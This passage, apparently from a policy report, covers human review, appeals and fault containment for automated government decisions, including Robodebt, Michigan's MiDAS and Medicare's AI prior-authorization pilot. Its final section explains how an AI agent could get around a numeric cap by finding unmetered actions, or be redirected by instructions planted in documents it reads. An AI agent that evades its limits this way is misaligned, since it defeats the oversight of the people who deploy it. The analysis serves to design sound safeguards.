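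A ban on overrides may not remove discretion. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can go back and describe the person's mobility as slightly worse. The new result then looks consistent, and nobody can tell from the record that the assessor disagreed with the original one.

Nobody has published how often the IAT is wrong or how often assessors would improve on it, the two figures that would settle the argument. The independent review could estimate both by having a second clinician assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's result. Until then, a limited override seems safer, because a few months without enough care can do lasting harm, while the government can lower an over-generous package later.

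### Overrides that improve the rule

A government could limit overrides by letting assessors move someone up or down by only one level, or by requiring a second clinician to agree. The escalation pathway is a version of the second option. It should produce more consistent decisions than leaving each assessor to decide alone, but it adds a delay and leaves out people whose cases are simple yet wrongly classified.

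Another option is to let clinicians override results freely but require them to record a reason, then check a sample. Each month the department could draw 200 overrides and 200 accepted results at random and ask other clinicians to assess those people afresh. The accepted results need checking too, because that would reveal mistakes nobody overrode.

If the clinicians agreed with most of the overrides that cited a progressive illness, the department could add a question about such illnesses to the form, and assessors would no longer need to override those cases. If the clinicians disagreed with most of the overrides that cited family circumstances, the department could restrict the use of that reason.

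The same sample would show which assessors' overrides prove correct, and the bail study suggests that the differences between assessors could be large. The department should judge assessors by how often their overrides are correct, not by how often they override. Otherwise an assessor's safest course is to accept every result, as nearly all the Polish staff did.

Green would go further and require agencies to show evidence that human review works before they adopt an algorithm, then submit that evidence for public approval. This would have helped at the benefit office, where a trial on a few hundred old claims could have shown whether officials catch wrong demands. However, the process would be slow for minor systems, and an agency could pass a trial with well-rested volunteers, then give its real staff two minutes a case. The head of the office should therefore be responsible for both the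 trial and the time reviewers get in practice.

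## Giving affected people a way to contest decisions

Even careful reviewers will miss mistakes that the person who receives the demand can spot at once. The fruit picker knows he earned nothing in January, and he may have the payslips and bank statements to prove it. If he can challenge the demand, he can give the office this information and has a chance to avoid paying money he doesn't owe.

### The parts of a working challenge

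The fruit picker has to learn about the decision and understand it well enough to dispute it. He must also be able to keep his money while he waits, and reach someone who can change the result. The office then has to fix whatever caused the mistake.

| Part | What the benefit office would do | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Write before taking any money, and say that a program calculated the debt | People first hear of a debt when their benefit falls |
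| Specific reasons | State the figures, the period and the rule | Appeals ask what the debt is for, or dispute the wrong thing |
| Pause in enforcement | Take nothing until the appeal ends | People win after they have already paid or fallen behind on rent |
| Reviewer who can change the result | Assign an official who can examine payslips and cancel the debt | Internal reviews change almost nothing, but courts reverse many of the same decisions |
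| Repair of the rule | Report the cause of each successful appeal to whoever maintains the program | People keep winning on the same ground |

People may not read the notices they are sent. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, posted fraud notices to online accounts that many people had stopped using. A benefit office could phone a sample of claimants who haven't replied to a debt notice and ask whether they knew about the debt.

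One drawback of a pause is that some people who owe money will appeal only to delay paying. American courts have weighed this drawback differently for different benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, since the person might have nothing to live on while waiting. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The benefit office's poorer claimants are more like the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

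Reviewers who just rerun the program will get the same answer, and they can do little else if they are bound by its result, as Australia's aged care delegates were.

Robodebt had no process for correcting its rule after someone won an appeal. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in 2017 that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Carney's rulings therefore helped only the people whose cases he heard, and the department kept sending demands until 2019.

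### Technological due process

Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation weakens the protections American law gives people who challenge a decision. The law gives individuals notice and a hearing when a decision is about them, and it lets the public comment on general rules. Programmers may accidentally change a policy when they turn it into code, which creates a new rule without public comment. The program then applies that rule to individuals, who can't find it in the published law. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007, and the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

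Citron proposed that automated systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so that notices can give the real reasons for a decision. She also proposed teaching hearing officers about automation bias and requiring them to explain in writing how far they had relied on the computer. She wanted agencies to publish their code and test it.

Citron also argues that courts should change how they weigh costs under *Mathews*, by counting the benefit to everyone affected by a fault in a program. A court that considers only one person's debt of 500 will not pay an expert 20,000 to examine the program. But if the same fault has produced 3,000 false debts of that size, 1.5 million is at stake, and the expert's fee is small by comparison.

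An audit trail works best for fixed rules, because a learned model may have no readable rule to record. Even then, the office responsible for the decision has to give the claimant some explanation.

### What an explanation must contain

The main European ruling on this question is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score showing very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet explained nothing further, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that.

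The EU court held that a person subject to an automated decision covered by Article 22 can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be short and easy to understand, so a company cannot just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. Nor can it refuse because the system is complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent the complainant.

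The benefit office could explain the fruit picker's debt in several ways:

- "Our system found an overpayment." He has nothing to dispute.
- "You would owe nothing if you had earned 6,000 or less last year." This reveals that the office used his annual income, and he might work out the rest.
- "You earned 12,000 last year. We divided this by 12 and got 1,000 a month, which is above the limit of 500." He can see the mistake immediately.

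An explanation of what would have changed the result can be true and still hide a bad rule. For a learned model, this kind of explanation may be the best available, but several different changes might each have reversed the result, and the office would choose which to mention. For a fixed rule, the office should give the calculation. A single claimant mostly needs their own figures, whereas Civio needed BOSCO's code to check the whole program.

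A company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected that approach because the interests have to be weighed case by case.

This stops companies from ending a challenge just by claiming secrecy, but it relies on a judge or regulator who can understand the material. It is also slow, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as this case took. The EU court ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had found in the customer's favour, and the case then returned to Vienna.

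### Why appeals mislead as a measure of error

An office can have few successful appeals even when most of its decisions are wrong, so it may overestimate how good its decisions are. Suppose the benefit office's low threshold produces 6,700 demands, 4,900 of them wrong, and the office sends them all automatically. If a tenth of the wrongly charged people appeal and all of them win, the office reverses 490 demands. It could truthfully report that it had reversed only 7% of its demands, although 73% were wrong.

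The success rate of appeals is also misleading, because it depends on how many of the 1,800 people who do owe money appeal. The next table assumes that reviewers always decide correctly.

| Wrongly charged people who appeal | People who owe money and appeal | Share of demands reversed | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 7% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 7% | 73% |
| 2% | 10% | 1% | 35% |
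| 50% | 10% | 37% | 93% |

The program has the same true error rate in every row. The success rate of appeals matches it only when both groups appeal equally often, and the office cannot know whether they do without checking a random sample of demands. A fall in appeals could mean that the program has improved or that the form has become harder to find.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide this cover and often require doctors to get prior authorization, meaning the insurer's approval before a treatment. Both people and software make these decisions, so the figures show how appeals work rather than how accurate AI is.

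In 2024 Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 9% of all denials, at least in part.

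The HHS Office of Inspector General measured errors more directly. Its *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13% of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers reversed their denials in only about 3% of cases, according to Advisory Board (2022).

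If the audit's 13% rate also held in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests. Applying the success rate of appeals to every denial would give 3.3 million, about six times as many. The audit is older and covered only 15 large insurers, but its result is more believable because the auditors chose the cases, whereas doctors probably appeal the denials they expect to overturn. KFF also points out that a successful appeal can mean the doctor sent a document missing from the original request.

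Some reversal rates are high enough to cast doubt on the original decisions. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and doctors appealed 18% of these denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those appealed (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*). UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% (Becker's, *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*). At such rates, patients who appeal usually get approved after a delay, while those who don't appeal remain denied.

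A high reversal rate can also be a sign of a good appeals process. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace have no automatic outside review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% on the marketplace. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers look at their denials more carefully. The benefit office could also automatically send every appeal it rejects to an independent reviewer.

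### Content moderation under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms most of what they need to contest a moderation decision. A platform that removes a post must tell the user why, and whether it used automation to decide. The user has at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. An outside body can then review the dispute, though its decision isn't binding.

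Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci found that the eight largest social media platforms filed 353 million statements of reasons, which explain moderation decisions, in the first 100 days of the public database created under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

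That 52% comes from a tiny and unusually persistent group of users. It may also include wins by default, because at least one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, finds for the user if the platform doesn't supply the post. The Act also requires platforms to publish estimated error rates for their automated moderation. These rates could be much more useful than appeal figures if platforms calculate them from random samples and let outsiders verify them.

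### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial in six states. One private company in each state uses AI to review requests for treatments such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The software may approve a request, but a clinician has to review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

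CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings associated with their reviews. Congress's audit office found that CMS calculates their pay from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. The share can reach 25%, according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the trial. The article also says that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

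CMS has several safeguards against this. A doctor can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, at the company's expense. CMS audits decisions and reduces payments for poor quality, and a company gets nothing for a refusal that a patient later overturns on appeal. But the reduction for poor quality is only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records.

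Appeals leave a large gap in patients' protection because patients can appeal only a denied claim, which exists only once they have had the treatment. Someone who gives up on treatment after a refusal has no claim to appeal, so the company can still be paid. KFF found that patients and doctors appealed only 6.4% of denied requests in traditional Medicare in 2022. If they appeal WISeR refusals at the same rate, appeals will put a company's payment at risk for only about one refusal in 16.

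The first months went badly in several states. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of the records released to EFF. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although CMS had promised answers within three. Ohio's contractor told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything until it was. In Washington, the state university's hospitals waited an average of 15 to 20 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs and questionable patterns of denials.

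In Texas, the approval rate for requests rose from about 62% at first to 84% after a physician's review, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the initial refusals. This suggests that they did not simply accept the software's answer, but also that the first screening was poor.

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared use of the targeted treatments in the six states with use in the rest of the country, before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted treatments by 19.5%, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

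The case for WISeR is that traditional Medicare pays for each service, so doctors can earn more by doing procedures that patients don't need and may be hurt by. Average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Prior authorization also tells doctors in advance whether Medicare will pay. An earlier trial of it for non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. WISeR may save only modest amounts at first, though, because prior authorization doesn't lower prices, and rising prices account for most of the growth in skin-substitute spending.

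Opponents of Medicare's AI pilot program, such as Yaver (2026) in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argue that it creates barriers and delays care for the patients who most need it. They also object to its secrecy. CMS and Humata, the contractor for Oklahoma, declined to tell Bloomberg Government how Humata's algorithm works (*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*). CMS can reply that the coverage rules are public and that a clinician makes each refusal. This helps a doctor who disputes how a clinician applied a rule, but not a doctor who suspects that the software misread the patient's file.

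Checking expensive and overused treatments in advance is reasonable, but it doesn't require paying the checker a share of the savings. CMS could pay a fixed fee per review and have independent doctors examine a random sample of refusals, including those where the patient gave up. The sample would also help answer Neprash's question.

### The cost of appeals

Appeals take up staff time as well as claimants' time. If people appeal a tenth of the benefit office's 6,700 demands and each case takes two hours, the work comes to 1,340 hours a year, somewhat less than one full-time job. If they appeal half, it comes to 6,700 hours, or about four jobs. An office that hasn't hired enough staff for this will develop a backlog, and the pause in enforcement will last longer for everyone.

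AI could easily cause such an increase. Services such as Counterforce Health and Fight Health Insurance already use language models to draft appeals against American health insurers. These tools help people who would struggle to write a letter, and many of the extra appeals may be justified. But a model can also invent facts or write ten pages when one payslip would be enough. The office might then use AI to screen the appeals, and that AI could repeat the original system's mistake.

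A short form would help more than a ban on AI. It could show the monthly earnings the office used and let the claimant mark any wrong figures and attach a payslip. Good writing would then matter less, and an official could check most cases in minutes. The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to warn people who frequently file plainly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. A benefit office should be more careful with such a power, because a confused claimant may complain repeatedly about a real debt.

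Appeals also favour people who know how to complain. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,900 wrongly charged people have an adviser or a relative who is good with forms, and 400 of them appeal. Only 90 of the other 3,900 do. The total is still 490, but a fifth of the victims get more than four-fifths of the corrections. Free advice would narrow that gap, but it would also increase the number of appeals.

### Correcting everyone in the same position

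When an appeal reveals a fault in the program, the office can correct the decision for everyone the fault affected without waiting for them to complain. Suppose averaging caused 3,000 of the 4,900 wrong demands, and unrelated mistakes caused the rest. If a tenth of the wrongly charged people appeal, appeals alone correct 490 demands. If the office instead responds to the first few successful appeals by recalculating every averaged debt from monthly payroll records, it corrects all 3,000. Appeals by a tenth of the other 1,900 people correct another 190.

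To do this, the office needs a log that shows which rule produced each demand, and records good enough to recalculate the debt. It still needs individual appeals, because they may be how it discovers the fault, and because the log won't show that an employer entered a payment under the wrong person's number.

The office and its claimants may disagree about who is in the same position. An office that wants to limit refunds could correct only fruit pickers' debts, although averaging also affects students and supply teachers. An independent reviewer should therefore define the group. Recalculation could also show that some people owe more than the office originally demanded. If the office collected the difference, claimants would have a reason to fear any appeal. The legislature could avoid this by allowing automatic corrections only in the claimant's favour.

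Reopening old cases costs money, and governments usually set deadlines for appeals so that they can plan their budgets. That is a fair reason to refuse a late appeal about one person's disputed facts, but a much weaker one when the office's own program caused the mistake and its records identify the people affected. Those who have already paid should get refunds without applying, because many of them will have assumed that the demand was correct.

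## Limiting how far an error can spread

Refunding everyone harmed by a fault is much easier if the office stops it after 1,000 cases than after 100,000. How far a mistake spreads depends mainly on whether it is in a single case or in something that many cases share.

### Independent errors and common faults

Suppose officials decide the benefit office's 100,000 claims, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, regardless of the others. The office can expect 1,000 errors a year. The standard deviation, a measure of how much that number typically varies, is

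√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31

In about 95 years out of 100, the office would make between 938 and 1,062 errors, so it can plan its appeals staff and refunds with some confidence.

Now suppose a program applies one rule to every claim, and there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong for everyone. The average is still 1,000 errors, but the office will make either none or 100,000. This is an extreme case of a common fault, which is a single mistake in a rule, model or data source that affects every case relying on it. If each appeal takes two hours, an office that staffed for the average would have 2,000 hours available for 200,000 hours of work if the rule is wrong.

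Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two cases, the standard deviation for N cases with error rate p is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

If 100,000 decisions each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 31. A correlation of only 0.01 between errors raises it to about 995. Officials' errors can also be correlated, for example if they all attended the same misleading training course.

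Defenders of automation reply that a single repair to a shared rule fixes it for everyone. If a hundred officials misread the law in different ways, a manager has to find and correct each of them, whereas a programmer might fix the program in an afternoon. This is a good argument if somebody finds the fault early, the records show whom it affected, and a refund can undo most of the harm. An office that processes 400 claims each working day and finds a fault after a week has 2,000 cases to correct. If a program processes the whole year's claims in one night, the office has 100,000. Somebody also has to repair the fault after finding it, which in Robodebt's case did not happen until 2019.

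### Michigan's fraud system

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. MiDAS searched for mismatches between claimants' and employers' information and issued findings of fraud "without any human intervention", as the lawyer Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015).

A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show that anyone lied. An employer may record wages on payday, for example, while the worker reports them for the week they were earned. The data may also have been faulty. Government Technology reported that state officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem importing records from a 30-year-old mainframe.

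The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so $1,500 brought a penalty of $6,000, plus interest. The state could also seize wages and tax refunds, according to an article submitted to the Maryland General Assembly. Theresa Martin, who had claimed benefits in 2013 while underemployed, received a bill for almost $9,000, Northern Express reported. She was later cleared.

According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), many people missed the online notices from Michigan's unemployment agency, and the state auditor found in 2016 that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, which prevented them from appealing in time. Of the cases that reached an appeal, only 8% ended with the fraud finding upheld.

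MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in those 22 months. The state reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That rate should not be applied to all the cases, because the review covered findings the computer had made by itself and staff had played some part in most of the rest, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The article in the Maryland testimony instead counts 40,195 fully automatic findings, 85% of them wrong. By August 2017 the state had reversed 70% of its fraud cases, according to Deadline Detroit. The lower overall rate suggests that staff involvement prevented some mistakes, though far too few.

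The agency could have noticed the problem from the number of fraud cases it found in 2014, which was more than 26,000, over five times the yearly average. Government Technology reported that, according to the agency's records, officials should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings.

Stopping the program did not undo the harm. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency said the state had begun refunding more than $20.8 million, but some people still had trouble after the agency cleared them. Bridge Michigan described one claimant who had been cleared of fraud, yet the state was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for the old debt.

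Claimants sued the state and the companies that built the system. A court order barred the agency from making fraud findings by computer alone. In a separate class action, *Bauserman*, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed that year to settle the case for $20 million, seven years after the automatic findings ended.

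### Why a second model is a weak check

An office could ask a second AI model to check each demand before sending it. This helps less than one might expect because different models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one dataset of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so buying better models may not prevent shared errors.

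Newer models have the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

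For these three models, the answer is about 1.4.

Suppose the benefit office's program and its checker are each wrong on 8% of claims, and their errors have the same correlation of 0.56. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on 640 of the 100,000 claims, but with the correlation, both are wrong on about 4,800. The checker therefore misses about 60% of the program's errors, whereas an independent checker would miss 8%.

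Adding more models to a vote doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, their answer differed from the majority answer of 100 people 9% of the time, though some of the questions were ambiguous. The pattern also appears in questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time.

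Choosing a very different model may or may not help. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five smaller open models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of the three leading models from different companies alone was still slightly more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

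A second model can still be useful. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that wrote the pieces and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. In the benefit office, a payslip would usually be a stronger check than another model.

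### Ways to contain a fault

Since no check catches everything, an office also needs to limit how much damage an undetected fault can do. Suppose the benefit office normally sends about 1,700 demands a year, or 33 a week.

| Measure | What the office might do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running | Let the program score claims for three months while officials decide them as before | The office pays for both |
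| Staged release | Give the program 1% of claims, then 10%, then all of them | The benefits of automation arrive later |
| Daily cap | Send no more than 20 demands a day | A backlog after a busy period |
| Delay | Wait two months before deducting any money | Some real debts become harder to collect |
| Alarm | Investigate if demands exceed 50 in a week | Staff spend time on false alarms |
| Automatic halt | Stop all demands until a named official restarts the program | Correct demands stop too |

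Running the new system in parallel with the old process is the safest way to start, because the new system's results affect nobody. In Michigan, a parallel run would have shown the new system finding several times as much fraud as the old process. But no letters go out during a parallel run, so it cannot show whether people would read them.

With staged release, a first batch of 1% limits the harm to 1,000 cases, provided the office finds the fault before starting the next batch. If the fault affects everyone, checking a few dozen decisions will reveal it. If it affects one claim in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that the first batch contains no affected claims. A trial in July would also miss the problem with the fruit picker's income, because he claims benefits in winter. The office has to allow time for complaints too, since a week without any is weak evidence that the batch is sound if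 people have a month to appeal.

A daily cap limits the damage even from a fault nobody anticipated. If the office takes ten working days to notice a problem, a cap of 20 demands a day limits the damage to 200 demands. In Michigan, a cap at twice the usual number of fraud findings would have allowed roughly 10,000 in 2014 instead of 26,000. That is still a lot of people, but reaching the cap every day would have given managers a good reason to investigate.

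An alarm at 50 demands a week would rarely go off by chance if the normal number is 33, although a seasonal rise in claims could trigger it. The alarm would miss a fault that changed who received demands but not how many there were, such as a payroll file with every name shifted down by one row. The office should also watch the average debt, the types of worker affected and the share of appeals that succeed. A new program has no normal level yet, so the first alarms have to use figures from the old process.

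A delay protects people only if someone uses the time to look for mistakes. Stopping a system can also cause harm. The benefit office can safely stop sending demands for a few days, but if it stops a program that pays benefits, some households will run out of money. Instead of stopping, that program could repeat the previous month's payments until someone repairs it.

### Automatic halts in the US stock market

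American stock exchanges have had automatic trading halts, known as circuit breakers, since the crash of 1987. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of large companies' share prices, with the previous day's close. The US government's investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives three thresholds.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
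| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

These halts are rare. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?* lists one in 1997, under an earlier version of the rules, and four in March 2020, all at the 7% level. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, the index fell by as much as 5.97% in a day, short of the 7% threshold, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Stock tumult dredges up memories of COVID trading halts in U.S* (2025).

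Individual companies' shares have their own limits, which regulators introduced after a sudden crash in May 2010. Exchanges set a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $100 can trade only between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

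On 24 August 2015, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell 7.8% within minutes of the market opening. The index itself fell only 5.2%, so it did not trigger the trading halt set at 7%. Securities and Exchange Commission staff explained the difference in a research note summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. Many shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index used Friday's closing prices for them until they did, so the threshold was applied correctly but to old data.

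The limits on single securities produced the opposite problem. They paused trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) linked the pauses to a surge in trading and a shortage of standing offers to buy and sell. The funds that most closely followed the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least, so a safeguard designed for individual securities was responding to a shock that many of them shared.

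Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of the pauses came while prices were recovering. The bands work in both directions, so a fund that fell from $100 to $80 and had a 10% band around its new price would hit the upper limit at $88 on its way back. When that happened, the safeguard delayed the correction of a price that was too low.

Exchanges and regulators afterwards revised how exchanges set the bands when trading resumes (Federal Register, 2017). They later stopped doubling the width of the bands in the first 15 minutes of the day, according to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). A benefit office could learn similar lessons from a practice run in which staff feed the alarm out-of-date figures and then try to restart the program after a halt.

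### Whether halts calm or hasten selling

The usual argument for a trading halt is that it gives people time to find errors, read the news and decide what shares are worth. A pause can also bring in buyers who need time to raise money. Analysts at the Brazilian bank BTG Pactual say halts help contain panic, according to Exame's *Circuit breaker* (2026).

Critics answer that investors know where the threshold is. Anyone who fears being unable to sell during a halt has a reason to sell before it starts, which pushes the market towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which prices become much more volatile near the threshold and a halt becomes more likely. The paper's market data supported these predictions. In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall.

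China's trading halts in January 2016 are the best-known example of halts that went wrong. The rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two days in the first week, and regulators suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to new information. The American thresholds are further apart, which makes a rush from one to the next less likely.

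Other cases are harder to interpret because nobody knows how far the index would have fallen without a halt. By 13 July 2026, South Korea's main index had triggered 13 halts since 2000, seven of them in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *South Korea's Kospi Halts Trading After 8% Plunge; SK Hynix Slides 12%* (2026). The threshold there is an 8% fall. On 4 March, the index fell more than 12%. On 15 October, it closed down 7.57%, a slightly smaller fall than the one that had triggered the halt, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). The same uncertainty applies to the four American halts in March 2020, after which the index never reached the 13% threshold on the same day.

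The magnet effect should be a smaller problem for the benefit office, because claimants gain nothing by receiving a repayment demand sooner. It could become serious if the office stopped approving hardship grants once the month's total passed a published limit. People would then apply as early as possible, even if some could have waited, and the office would reach the limit sooner.

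## Delegating to AI agents

A cap of 20 demands a day limits the benefit office's program because the program can affect people only by sending demands. An AI agent can affect people in many more ways. If told to recover an overpayment, it could email the claimant's employer or ask another company's agent to trace a new address. If the office capped the agent's demands, the agent might send the claimant a friendly message suggesting that they pay now, which wouldn't count toward the cap.

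An agent chooses its own steps and may pass some of them to other agents, so the office can't set a threshold for every step in advance. Part of the mandate has to be in words, such as "don't put pressure on claimants". The agent has to interpret these instructions, and no program can check them by comparing two numbers.

### Instructed and enforced limits

An instructed limit is text that the agent is supposed to follow, while an enforced limit is built into other software, which blocks a forbidden action even if the agent attempts it. For example, an office could tell its agent not to read medical files, or it could enforce that limit by giving the agent a login that can't open them.

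Instructions can cover situations nobody foresaw, but they don't guarantee that the agent will comply. The agent may misread them, lose track of them during a long task, or follow conflicting instructions in a document it opens. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its valid permissions.

Enforced limits hold even when the agent is confused, as long as people have set them up correctly. But they cover only what someone can express as a check.

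| Enforced limit | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | The agent can't open medical files | It can misuse any file it can open |
| Spending cap | It can't spend more than the cap | Bad purchases below the cap |
| Expiry date | Its authority ends even if everyone forgets about it | Anything it does before then |
| Approval for listed actions | A person can stop a demand before it goes out | Actions missing from the list, and approvals nobody thought about |

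*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines exceeding delegated authority as using a permission nobody granted, spending over budget or acting after the time limit. Outside software can detect all of these. But by this definition, an agent with permission to write to employers would not exceed its authority if it told one of them that an employee was a fraudster. Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that can read claim files and send emails can email a claim file to a stranger.

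Approval is the most flexible of the enforced limits, but it depends on people paying attention. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that people who receive too many requests may start approving them by habit. They suggest letting routine steps through and requiring a written justification when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. The system then has to recognise the high-stakes or uncertain steps, and if the agent makes that judgement, the approval rule becomes partly an instructed limit.

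### Buying shoes with a signed mandate

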